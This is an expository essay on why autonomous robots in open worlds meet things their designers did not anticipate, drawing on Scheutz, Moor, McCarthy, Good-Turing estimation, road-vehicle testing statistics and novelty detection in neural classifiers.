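# Why autonomous robots will make inadequate decisions in open worlds

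## The argument and its terms

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses at least some of its physical actions without a human deciding each one. Driverless taxis, pavement delivery robots, household vacuum cleaners and drones that follow their owners are examples. A welding arm on a car production line mostly is not. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by how much engineers can arrange beforehand. Engineers design the factory floor as well as the welding arm, so they can foresee most variations and prepare a response to each. Nobody designs a pavement or a family kitchen around a robot, and the textbook says that robots in such places inevitably encounter new situations that no one can fully specify in advance.

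Matthias Scheutz, a robotics researcher at Tufts University, drew a warning from the same fact. Scheutz (2014), in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, a manuscript that Springer published as a book chapter in 2016, argued that autonomous robots can, and likely will, make inadequate decisions because the world is open: it contains entities and events that their designers could not have anticipated. He wrote it as continuous prose. In steps, it comes to this:

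1. An autonomous robot makes some decisions itself.
2. The world in which it makes them contains things and events that its designers did not anticipate.
3. The safeguards that designers build into a robot cover only the cases they considered.
4. So some of the robot's decisions will be inadequate.

The premise about safeguards was based partly on the robots of the time. Scheutz and Malle (2014), in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, reported that robots were entering human societies with no provision for moral behaviour beyond a few protective measures, such as avoiding collisions and following human orders. Scheutz (2017), in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, still knew of no cognitive architecture (the software framework that connects a robot's perception, reasoning and action) with even rudimentary moral competence. Those reports are now dated, but the premise also has a more general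 basis, which is that people who write safeguards in advance write them for the situations they have thought of.

Scheutz adds that designers can't escape the problem simply by letting a robot learn from what it meets. They give up some control when they do this, because the robot's later behavior depends on experiences they did not choose and may never see. His remedy was to build moral competence into robots, though someone who accepts his account of the problem may still doubt that this would solve it.

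### Open worlds and new things

An open world is an environment that can contain objects, kinds of object, events or uses missing from the robot's model, which is whatever the robot has stored about what things exist and how they behave. In a closed world, by contrast, the agent knows every concept relevant to its task beforehand, according to *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a paper Scheutz co-wrote on a simulator for testing robots in open worlds. *NovelGym* also treats novelty as relative to the agent. Something is new to a robot if the robot has not experienced it and cannot derive it from what it already knows. A robot with good general knowledge therefore meets fewer new things on the same street than a robot that knows only a short list of things.

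The mildest case is a new instance, an unlisted object of a listed type. For example, a rescue robot that has a category for injured people may find one more of them than its instructions listed. A new kind is an object for which the robot has no category. A new event is one missing from the robot's model, such as a ceiling collapsing during the rescue. A new use is harder to spot because the object itself may be familiar. *MessyNav* (2026), a paper on robots that clear their own path through cluttered rooms, gives the example of a robot that may push a packaged extension cord aside but should leave the same cord alone once someone has plugged it into a socket.

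In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) use a finer hierarchy of novelty from a research programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Its eight levels are objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Chadwick and colleagues concede that even this list may not cover every possible novelty.

An object can be new to a robot without registering as new. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) defines registering as new by a novelty score. The agent computes this score for each object, for instance as its distance from the average of the examples in a known class, and an object that scores at or above a set threshold becomes a candidate for a new class. The paper calls such an object a "novel instance", though by the definitions above it is a new kind. An object that scores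 below the threshold goes into an old class, whether or not it belongs there, and the robot carries on as usual.

Scheutz speaks of things that designers could not have anticipated, but his argument only needs "unanticipated" to mean that the designers did not provide for something, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. This makes the premise much easier to defend. If the people who programmed a cleaning robot made no provision for pets, then a pet is unanticipated for that robot, even though everybody knows that homes contain pets.

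### What "inadequate" covers

Scheutz uses "inadequate" for any choice that falls short, from the merely suboptimal to a grave moral violation. A vacuum cleaner that takes the long way round an unfamiliar rug has made an inadequate decision, and so has a machine that leaves an injured person without help. This breadth makes the conclusion much less significant, because hardly anyone would dispute or worry about it if a wasted minute is enough to make it true.

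van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, made a related complaint about Scheutz's use of "harm". He had claimed that any ordinary decision can turn into a morally charged one, in which whatever the robot does may harm someone. They asked how autonomous the robot has to be, and whether harm means bodily injury only or also, say, the leaking of personal data from a home. On the wide meaning, they pointed out, a phone or a kettle would fall under the argument as well. The complaint is fair. It bears most heavily on what Scheutz wanted to do about the problem, but it is also a reason to ask of any alleged failure how bad it was.

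Harm is also distinct from inadequacy. Scheutz grants that a robot cannot always avoid inflicting harm, particularly in a dilemma where every option hurts someone. A robot that picks the least harmful option in such a dilemma has made an adequate decision, even though it caused harm. A robot may also make an inadequate decision in an empty room and hurt nobody.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

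Scheutz uses a distinction from the philosopher James Moor to describe the kind of safeguard robots have. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, calls a machine an implicit ethical agent if its makers have built ethical considerations, typically safety or security, into its design. Aircraft carry devices that warn pilots when the ground or another plane is too close. Cash machines check that the account holds enough money and often limit daily withdrawals. Neither device represents anything about safety or honesty. Their makers did the ethical thinking, and the machines carry out what Moor calls "automatic ethical actions for fixed situations".

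An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. It has general principles, or at least acts as if it does, and applies them to the case. Moor allows that the difference may sometimes be only one of degree. He adds a further type at each end of the scale. Ethical impact agents are any machines whose actions have ethical consequences. Full ethical agents also have consciousness and free will, and normal adult humans are the prime example.

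The words "fixed situations" connect Moor's distinction with Scheutz's argument. An implicit agent is only as good as the match between the fixed situations its makers planned for and the ones it encounters. Moor's example of a mismatch, which he repeats in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), is a program that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year. It works until the end of 1999, then places new dates before old ones. The program didn't change, but the dates went beyond those its programmers had provided for, even though any of them could have foreseen the year 2000.

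Explicit agents face this difficulty too, because a machine that reasons from principles has to recognise what is in front of it before it can apply them. Moor thought the most serious objection to robot ethics was that computers lack common-sense knowledge and do not work very well in open environments.

### A cat, a doll and a sudden stop

Scheutz uses hypothetical cases to illustrate the problem, and the robots in them fail at different points. In one case, a robot vacuum cleaner encounters a cat. The robot may steer round chair legs very competently but have no category for animals. Its program would then treat running into the cat's tail as no worse than running into a curtain, and would have no safeguard to protect the cat.

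A careful designer might sensibly make a robot treat crying as a sign of a child in distress, but a crying doll would trigger the same response. If the robot drops something urgent to attend to the doll, the fault lies in a safeguard that the designer did include, which has responded to something the designer did not have in mind. The robot may have no sign that it has met something new.

In the warehouse case, a robot's sudden stop injures a worker. This case is the most awkward for designers because engineers put emergency stops into robots to protect people, and this one may have worked exactly as they intended. Whether a halt is safe depends on the robot's situation at that moment, such as who is close behind it or how firmly its load is resting, and a rule that prescribes stopping does not account for these conditions.

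### The gap in the argument

The conclusion does not follow from the premises as stated, because a robot may handle something well even if its designers did not anticipate it.

Something new to a robot is often irrelevant to its task. Goel and colleagues give the example of a lamp's height, which is a novel concept for an automated vacuum cleaner but has no bearing on cleaning the floor. Chadwick and colleagues imagine a military system that models missiles as having a maximum range of 50 km and then encounters one that flies 51 km. The longer range is technically new to the system but most likely makes no difference, and they class it as a "nuisance novelty".

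A general rule may also cover a case that the designers did not anticipate. A robot that keeps clear of every solid object will pass a rolled-up yoga mat in a hallway without having a category for yoga mats. Goel and colleagues describe flipping the layout of a simulated room. An agent that has assumed a particular layout is then in a new world, but one that measures the distance to whatever surrounds it may not be. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that lift doors have sensors so that they do not close on people, and that lawn mowers have guards over their blades. The door's designer did not have to anticipate each person who might stand in it. Where no safety feature is adequate, they add, people can restrict where the machine works, as they keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. The warehouse case limits this reply, because there the general safety rule causes the damage, but the reply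 still refutes any claim that a robot must mishandle whatever its designers did not anticipate.

And sometimes a robot is simply lucky. The vacuum cleaner turns left for reasons of its own and misses the cat.

Safety engineers for road vehicles make the same distinction. The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from the limits of a design rather than from a broken part. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that engineers using the standard classify driving scenarios as known or unknown and, separately, as hazardous or not hazardous, so an unknown scenario may or may not be hazardous.

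So the argument also needs the premise that, in at least some unanticipated cases, neither a general rule nor luck will produce an adequate choice. This premise is believable, but a stronger conclusion requires a stronger version of it.

### Possible, nearly certain, or frequent

In different places in the chapter, Scheutz writes that robots "can" make inadequate decisions, that they "likely will" or "almost certainly" will, and that they will "inevitably" inflict harm. These are at least three separate claims, and they need different support.

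The weakest claim is that failure is possible. One coherent example is enough to establish it, and the cat, the doll and the warehouse are each an example. The claim is true but not very informative, because it also applies to lawn mowers.

A stronger claim is that at least one failure is nearly certain across a large deployment. This is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that any one decision is inadequate because of something unanticipated, and let the robots make *n* decisions, each independent of the rest. A single decision turns out adequate with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Hence

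P(at least one inadequate decision) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% over a million decisions and more than 99% over five million. A robot can reach these totals quickly if every small choice counts as a decision. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a drone's trajectory planner runs about ten times a second, so it produces a million plans in roughly 28 hours of flight.

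This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, though. Two of the drone's plans made a tenth of a second apart respond to almost the same scene, so if one is bad, the next probably is too. Suppose that the million decisions fall into 1,000 groups of 1,000, and that within a group either all fail or none does. Each decision still has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The chance of seeing any failure drops from 63% to about 0.1%, but failures now come 1,000 at a time. Robots that run the same software are somewhat like such a group, because a situation that makes one fail is likely to make the others fail too. It is therefore safer to let *n* count distinct situations than turns of a planning loop.

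In the formula, *p* is also fixed and above zero. If engineers repair the cause of each failure and the surroundings stay the same, *p* falls over time. Even so, at least one inadequate decision is very likely among thousands of robots working for years in changing places, though much less likely for one robot in a quiet flat.

Near-certainty of at least one failure does not imply that failures are frequent or grave. If *p* is one in a million, five million decisions yield five expected failures, and all five could be as minor as a detour around a rug. We can split *p* into the chance *q* that a decision involves something unanticipated and the chance *r* that the robot then chooses inadequately. If one decision in 10,000 involves something unanticipated and the robot mishandles one in 100 of those, *p* is again one in a million. Scheutz's premise about the open world supports a *q* above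 zero, and the added premise about rules and luck running out supports an *r* above zero. Neither premise establishes how large *q* or *r* is, or how much damage an inadequate decision does.

Those quantities have to come from evidence. Carmakers are in the same position under ISO 21448. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), they must explicitly assess the risk from known scenarios and use statistical testing to prove that the risk from unknown ones is sufficiently low. The standard offers sixteen methods for evaluating the remaining risk but, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, none for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur.

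## Why no designer can list everything a robot will meet

Scheutz's argument represents the open world with one quantity, the chance that a decision involves something the designers didn't anticipate. Designers can lower that chance by adding to the robot's model, and with enough time and money they could add a great deal. But they can't expect to reduce it to zero, for both practical and logical reasons. Statisticians have ways to estimate how much the model leaves out.

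### Where the gaps come from

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) gave five reasons why, in their view, the engineer of a self-driving car or a hospital delivery robot clearly cannot predict every condition and event the machine may encounter.

People keep inventing things after a robot has left the factory. A pavement robot designed before rental scooters reached its city has no category for a scooter lying across the kerb. The maker may not release an update, and if it does, owners may not install it.

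Developers also leave out some unlikely cases on purpose to save money and time. They rely on something else to handle those cases, such as help from a person nearby. Each omission may be reasonable, but the risks add up. If developers skip 1,000 separate cases and each occurs on one trip in a million, about one trip in 1,000 will include one of them.

Makers sell successful robots all over the world, so some will end up in surroundings that the developers did not know or consider.

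Familiar things can also combine in unfamiliar ways. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, among reflected red lights, is an unusual case for a driverless taxi. Children, raincoats and reflections are all familiar, and only the combination is odd. The number of possible scenes doubles with each feature that may be present or absent, so just 30 features give about a billion scenes. A simulator that tested one every second would need 34 years. Engineers can safely skip most of those scenes because they call for the same action as similar scenes, but only if they know which ones to skip.

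The last reason is that people attack these systems. Criminals, hackers and foreign bodies look for a system's vulnerabilities, which Marron and colleagues define as the aspects its developers did not prepare for. A case that would almost never arise by chance becomes likely when someone tries to cause it.

Scheutz adds that people may use robots in ways their designers did not foresee. A hospital delivery robot is designed as a trolley, but a tired patient may lean on it like a walking frame. The robot then has a job nobody designed it for, even though nothing in the corridor is unfamiliar.

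These reasons differ in strength. A maker with more money could cover more cases, and a careful one could refuse to sell to places its engineers haven't studied. Neither step would stop people from inventing things, attacking robots or leaning on them. Marron and colleagues offer no measurements, so their reasons establish that gaps will exist but not how often a robot will encounter one.

Foreseeing a condition doesn't always help either. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) observed in *Autonomics* that engineers can conceive of many conditions that they cannot yet describe in the languages they use to specify behaviour. Even when they can describe a condition, they may still not know what the robot should do about it. Marron and colleagues also count an object as unexpected if the system has the right category but cannot match the object to it at the time. For example, a robot may fail to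 recognise a particular pedestrian even though its designer listed pedestrians.

### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, used the example of crossing a river to illustrate a related difficulty. His qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions that must hold for an action to succeed.

McCarthy (1980) illustrated this problem with the old puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowing boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A program can represent each stage by three digits, for the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. It then searches for a safe sequence of stages from 331 to 000.

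McCarthy then imagined an awkward listener who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. If the questioner rules out bridges, the listener suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When shown the standard solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. Once the questioner has dealt with those objections, the listener adds that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

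Designers cannot list every condition that a robot's plans depend on. A plan to carry a tray through a doorway works only if the door opens, the floor bears the robot's weight and nobody is crouching on the other side. Designers can add a check for each of these conditions, but there will always be others they have not included.

McCarthy proposed that a program store a general statement, such as that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, so that designers would not have to write the list. Unless the known facts imply otherwise, the program then conjectures that nothing prevents the crossing. He called this kind of conjecture circumscription. In *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, another part of the same paper, McCarthy (1980) explained that ordinary logic cannot do this because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows after more are added. A program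 that uses circumscription can withdraw its conclusion that the boat can cross when a leak is added to the known facts.

This answers the demand for a complete list, because the robot can act sensibly without one. But the conjecture may still be false. McCarthy noted that in a puzzle, convention guarantees that nothing relevant exists beyond what the text mentions or implies, whereas someone on an actual river bank should treat that assumption as a hypothesis. The robot might act on its plan at once or look for more facts first. Looking helps only if the robot can detect what is wrong, and a robot that cannot see the leak in the boat will set off anyway.

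Some of McCarthy's contemporaries suggested giving a low probability to bridges and sea monsters. He replied that people normally assume a situation is ordinary before they consider such things. Someone has to think of a sea monster before assigning it even a low probability.

### Severe uncertainty

In *Explorative Experiments* (2022), Viola Schiaffonati, a researcher at the Politecnico di Milano, treats the behaviour of autonomous robots as a case of severe uncertainty, by which she means incomplete knowledge that is hard to express even as probabilities. The uncertainty arises because the robot itself is complicated and because it interacts in complicated ways with surroundings that its designers do not know beforehand.

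Machine learning makes the robot harder to predict because an algorithm, rather than the designer, sets the details of its model. Schiaffonati mentions engineers who tested neural networks for recognising places. They learned only by experiment that some networks trained to classify whole scenes did better than networks trained to recognise objects.

Her main example is a team of robots that search a building for victims after a gas leak. The rescuers can choose between slow robots with long-range sensors and communication and faster robots with a shorter range. The better team depends on the building, and no one has a method for predicting which it will be before sending the robots in.

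She also describes a robot that must travel from one point to another past obstacles its designers did not model. If some of the obstacles are round, she writes, predicting what the robot will do is almost impossible. It may choose a bad route past them, move inaccurately, run into a software error or fail to carry out a planned action as expected. Ordinary software testing can remove some of these errors but, in her view, not all of them, because the designers do not control the environment and cannot tell which parts of it they have misrepresented until the robot is working there.

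The round obstacles are a weak example of something no one could foresee, because round objects are common and a designer could have included them. But they show how a small omission can make a robot's behaviour hard to predict. Schiaffonati also mentions early methods for estimating how a robot will perform in a setting where it has not yet worked, so prediction may be difficult but not hopeless.

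Her practical conclusion does not depend on the stronger claim. She argues that neither better design nor longer testing will remove the uncertainty, so people should introduce such robots gradually and watch what happens. Rescuers might first use them in small buildings with no victims, then move on to larger ones. This limits the damage from surprises while the designers learn from them.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

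McCarthy and Schiaffonati both doubt that probabilities can capture the unanticipated. They are mostly right about individual surprises, but designers can sometimes estimate the total chance of meeting any unseen type without naming any of them. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War while trying to break the German Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. It estimates what statisticians call the missing mass, which *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) defines as the total probability of everything absent from the sample.

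The idea behind it is simple. Suppose a robot has logged *n* encounters with objects. Take one encounter out of the log and check whether its type appears anywhere in the rest. The type will be missing only if the robot met it exactly once. Repeat this for every encounter, and the share that would have been new, given all the others, is the number of types seen once, *N*₁, divided by *n*. The robot's next encounter is in almost the same position as the one taken out, so

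P(next encounter is of an unseen type) ≈ *N*₁ / *n*.

If a robot has logged 10,000 encounters and 50 types appear in the log just once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. This estimate is slightly high on average, because each logged encounter had only 9,999 others to match, while the next will have 10,000.

The estimate requires future encounters to come from the same mixture as past ones, so a log from a dry summer can't be used to estimate what a robot will meet in snow. It also requires encounters to be classified correctly. If a robot files unfamiliar objects under familiar classes, it will record too few types seen only once, and its makers will think it has met nearly everything.

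*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to failures. A developer tests a system on one task after another and wants to stop when the chance of a new sort of failure is small enough. A developer who checks an ordinary estimate after every test may stop when the estimate happens to be too low. Li and colleagues construct an upper bound on this chance that holds after all the tests simultaneously, with a probability the developer chooses, so it stays valid whenever the developer decides to stop. They tried it on records of software agents writing code. The method doesn't require the agents to contain a list of failures, and a robot's developers could use it in the same way if they could draw test situations from the conditions the robot will actually work in.

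#### How fast first encounters become rare

The part of the world that robots have not yet seen can shrink slowly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fleet of driverless cars operates in a world with 10,000 rare types of thing and meets each type at random, on average once per 10 million miles. The fleet then meets some rare thing about every 1,000 miles.

The chance that the fleet has not met a given type after *m* miles is *e*^(−*m*/10,000,000). After 10 million miles this is *e*^(−1), or about 37%, so the fleet has still not met about 3,700 types. It comes across one of them about every 2,700 miles. The Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of types met exactly once (about 3,700) by the total number of rare encounters (about 10,000), also gives 37%.

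After another 90 million miles, the chance that a given type is still unseen falls to about one in 22,000, and the average number of unseen types is below one half. A new type now appears about once every 22 million miles. In such a world, the designers could nearly finish their list by driving.

Li and colleagues prove that if the mix of tasks stays fixed and the system's possible outputs could in principle be put in a numbered list, however long, then the chance of an unseen failure never rises as testing continues and eventually approaches zero. They do not establish how much testing this takes. Without assumptions about the mix, they note, any upper limit on this chance set before testing would have to be 100%, because there is always some possible mix with so many rare failures that nearly all of them remain unseen.

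The illustration also assumes that every type is equally rare. Suppose there are a million more types, each of which the fleet meets once per 10 billion miles. The fleet then meets one of them about every 10,000 miles. After 100 million miles it has met only about 1% of them, so even if engineers fix each surprise perfectly, a new one still arrives about every 10,000 miles. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post by Koopman, warns that simply driving, waiting for a failure and fixing it could be ineffective if surprises are heavy-tailed.

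New types may also keep appearing. Suppose one appears for every 100,000 miles the fleet drives, and each stays in the world and is as rare as each of the original 10,000. The number of unseen types falls as the fleet meets them, but levels off at 100. At that point the fleet meets an unseen type every 100,000 miles, as often as a new one appears, so first encounters continue at that rate however far the fleet drives.

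| Illustrative world | Miles between first encounters after 10 million miles | After 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 rare types, nothing new | about 2,700 | about 22 million |
| The same, plus a million much rarer types | about 2,100 | about 10,000 |
| 10,000 rare types, plus one new type per 100,000 miles | about 2,700 | about 100,000 |

After 10 million miles, the pattern of surprises looks the same whether or not new types of things keep arriving. A developer could watch surprises become rarer for years without being able to tell where the decline will stop. If new types also disappear, as fashions do, some will be gone before the fleet meets them, and first encounters will settle at a lower rate that is still above zero. In reality, the arrival of inventions depends more on time than on miles driven, so a larger fleet will have fewer first encounters per mile, though not fewer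 per year.

A robot may need to meet a thing more than once to handle it well. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the Good-Turing approach from types a system has never seen to types it has seen fewer than some minimum number of times. In the first world of the table, after 10 million miles, the fleet has met about 74% of the rare types never or only once.

No one knows which of these worlds a real street resembles. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises many developers for assuming they will have identified and handled enough objects and events before deployment. That assumption fails if hazards are numerous and individually very rare. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the large number of variables in any driving scene. Both conditions make the heavy-tailed world more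 plausible than the tidy one, at least for roads.

### What failure-free miles can prove

Developers can count failures instead of the types of things a robot might meet. If a fleet drives a long way without a failure, then nothing it met on the way, anticipated or not, caused one. Developers still have to work out how much this proves about future driving.

If *F* is the chance of a failure in any one mile, the chance of *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*, just as it was for decisions. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *F*, a fleet must drive far enough that a rate of *F* would have produced such a clean record only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *F*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

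*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F*.

This is the rule of three. After *n* miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

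A perfect record is also the most favourable case. If deaths occur at the human rate, developers need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without any would be enough evidence about them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence on deaths and injuries before release.

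Ten thousand cars at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. A company can gather this evidence once it has many cars on the road, but by then it has already exposed the public to whatever the cars handle badly.

The calculation also treats each mile as an independent sample from the same conditions with the same vehicle, so it is unclear how much the old miles count after a software update or a move to another city. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman called the RAND paper dated and pointed to later work on the limits of such calculations. Another participant replied that the RAND paper was consistent with older results in software reliability.

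Miles driven without a serious failure are better evidence of how rarely a fleet causes harm than of how rarely it meets something new. Suppose a fleet's encounters with new things have settled at one per 100,000 miles, and one in 100 of them ends in a serious failure. The fleet then has a serious failure every 10 million miles on average, and it would need 30 million miles without one to show that its failure rate is no higher than that. Over those 30 million miles, it would also make hundreds of choices about new things. Some would probably be inadequate in Scheutz's broad sense, but none would appear in a record of crashes.

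### Are broad classes enough?

Designers may object that they only need to foresee broad classes, such as "obstacle", because a general rule can cover things nobody listed, like the yoga mat in the hallway.

Harel and colleagues hope that better languages for describing the world will let engineers generalise, without specifying every new kind of object. Marron and colleagues describe a way to do this, in which a system defines classes by properties and records each object's properties whether or not it knows what the object is. Their example is a class of dangerous species, which contains any living thing that has big eyes or big teeth or can crawl. A robot that met its first snake would put it in this class because it crawls, even if the robot had no category for snakes.

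By the rule in this example, a robot would treat a baby as dangerous because it crawls, and a jellyfish as probably safe because it has no teeth and does not crawl. Marron and colleagues meant only to illustrate the mechanism, and a better list of properties would lead to fewer of these mistakes, but someone still has to choose the properties with particular dangers in mind.

Broad classes work when one response suits everything in the class, but often no single response does. Marron and colleagues imagine a delivery vehicle in a factory yard that finds its narrow route blocked by a large unknown object. The vehicle can push aside an empty cardboard box, but pushing a crate of glass or a person under a tarpaulin would be a serious mistake. The label "obstacle" is correct in every case, but it isn't enough to choose a response. If the vehicle always stopped and waited, an empty box would hold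 up the delivery all day.

A robot can identify every object correctly and still misread the scene. Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin, in *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds*, discuss a truck carrying traffic lights. A self-driving car could correctly recognise the lights and then wrongly obey them, perhaps by stopping on a motorway. Its designers foresaw traffic lights, but gave the car a response suited to lights beside a road, not lights on a truck.

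The choice of classes also affects the estimated chance of meeting something new. If a robot's log puts every obstacle in one class, the Good-Turing estimate of that chance will soon fall close to zero. Almost every encounter will count as new if the log instead classifies children by the colour of their boots. Neither result is much use to designers. They need classes in which two things count as the same type if the same response suits both. Li and colleagues allow something close to this by letting a developer count a failure as new only if the existing remedies would not have dealt with it.

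With types defined this way, the objection is strong. A general response covers many novelties, so *q*, the chance that a decision involves something unanticipated, is lower than a list of strange objects would suggest. But the remaining types can still be hard to foresee. Whether a box and a crate need different responses depends on what they contain and what the robot is about to do.

### Restricting where the robot works

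Makers can also restrict the conditions in which a robot operates. Its operational design domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they designed it to work. A driverless shuttle might run only on one campus, in daylight, at walking pace.

Restriction keeps the robot out of unfamiliar places and removes many rare types. If it removed nine in ten of the 10,000 types in the illustration and left the rest as common as before, first encounters would be ten times rarer at every stage. After 10 million miles, they would come about every 27,000 miles instead of every 2,700. Slow speeds also make many bad decisions less harmful.

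But a boundary keeps out only what its designers know how to exclude. Harel and colleagues consider a robot that parks cars, which is much simpler than a driverless taxi. Customers could still reasonably ask whether it would notice a child left in the back seat or a pet asleep under a parked car, and how it would react to someone running after it and shouting. All of this can happen within the car park, at low speed and in fine weather. Customers also bring new inventions into the car park in the boots of their cars.

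The robot must also stay inside its domain. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that society used to leave this to the human driver, who could see fog coming and pull over. A vehicle without a driver has to enforce its own limits, so it must recognise when conditions change, sometimes in the middle of a journey. Its makers then have to list every sign of the domain's edge that the vehicle must detect, instead of everything inside the domain. This list is usually shorter, but it may leave out a flooded underpass on a permitted street.

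A fenced warehouse without people is close to a closed world, so Scheutz's premise hardly applies there. A robot's environment is harder to restrict the more its usefulness depends on going where people go. The environments of Schiaffonati's rescue robots are among the hardest to restrict, because an earthquake determines which buildings they must enter and what state the rooms are in.

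## How perception and learned control respond to unfamiliar things

Some unlisted things will get past any boundary, and a robot's perception software is usually the first part to deal with them. In many robots, this software includes a classifier, which assigns each detected object to one of a fixed set of classes. Other parts of the robot use the class to predict how the object will move and to plan a path around it, so a wrong class can spoil an otherwise sound decision.

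### Why a standard classifier always finds a match

A standard classifier is a neural network that computes a score for each class it has learned. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. If there are three classes with scores *a*, *b* and *c*, the probability of the first class is

P(first class) = *e*^*a* / (*e*^*a* + *e*^*b* + *e*^*c*),

and the other two classes have *e*^*b* and *e*^*c* on top. The three probabilities always add up to one, whatever is in front of the camera.

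Suppose a car's classifier has learned the classes vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle, and an empty supermarket trolley rolls into the road. The trolley has wheels and a thin metal frame, so the network might compute scores of 1 for vehicle, 2 for pedestrian and 5 for bicycle. The exponentials of these scores are about 2.7, 7.4 and 148.4, which add up to 158.5. Dividing each by this total gives 1.7% for vehicle, 4.7% for pedestrian and 93.6% for bicycle. The car will treat the trolley as a bicycle, and may predict that it will travel along the lane with the traffic.

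The 93.6% measures only how much better "bicycle" fits than the other two classes. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities would have been the same if the network had found almost nothing familiar in the image and produced scores of −9, −8 and −5. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) reports that a handwritten-digit classifier given random noise predicted a digit with a probability of 91%.

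Designers can add a fourth class called "other" and train the network on assorted objects that belong in it. This helps with objects that resemble the training examples. But someone has to choose those examples, and a trolley that looks more like a bicycle than like any of them will still get the wrong label.

### Detecting that something is new

Open-set recognition means labelling objects from the known classes while rejecting objects that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection is broader and flags any input unlike the network's training data. A pedestrian in thick fog may be out of distribution for a network trained on sunny streets, although a pedestrian is not a new kind of object.

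Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, did much to present this as a safety problem. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he distinguished known unknowns, which a system can reason about explicitly, from unknown unknowns, which are missing from its models. If a classifier gives a distant figure a 50% chance of being a pedestrian and a 50% chance of being a cyclist, that uncertainty is a known unknown, and the car can slow down for either. The trolley is an unknown unknown for a classifier that has no suitable class. Dietterich argued that systems must be robust to both kinds before people use them where mistakes have serious consequences, such as in driving.

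Most detection methods compare a novelty score with a threshold, and the simplest method bases the score on the highest softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that this probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, so it is somewhat useful despite the noise example. But a car that rejected only objects whose highest probability was below 90% would still accept the trolley. A method that uses the raw scores can do better in some cases because it can distinguish a highest score of 5 from a highest score of −5.

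*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that methods based on raw scores work as well as they do because they detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If so, a familiar object can hide an unfamiliar one in the same image. A pedestrian walking beside the trolley would supply plenty of familiar features, so these methods might classify the whole image as ordinary.

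Any threshold is also a compromise between missing new kinds of object and raising false alarms. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a robot meets 100,000 objects, of which 100 are of new kinds, and that its detector flags 95% of the new objects but also 5% of the familiar ones. It would flag 95 new objects and 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Engineers could raise the threshold until the detector flagged only one familiar object in 1,000. That would leave about 100 false alarms, but the detector might then miss 60 of the 100 new objects.

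The rarer new kinds of object are, the more false alarms a detector produces for each one it catches. If they make up one object in 100,000, the first detector produces about 5,000 false alarms per catch. A robot that stopped for every alarm would be useless, but it would gain little from the detector if it ignored most of them.

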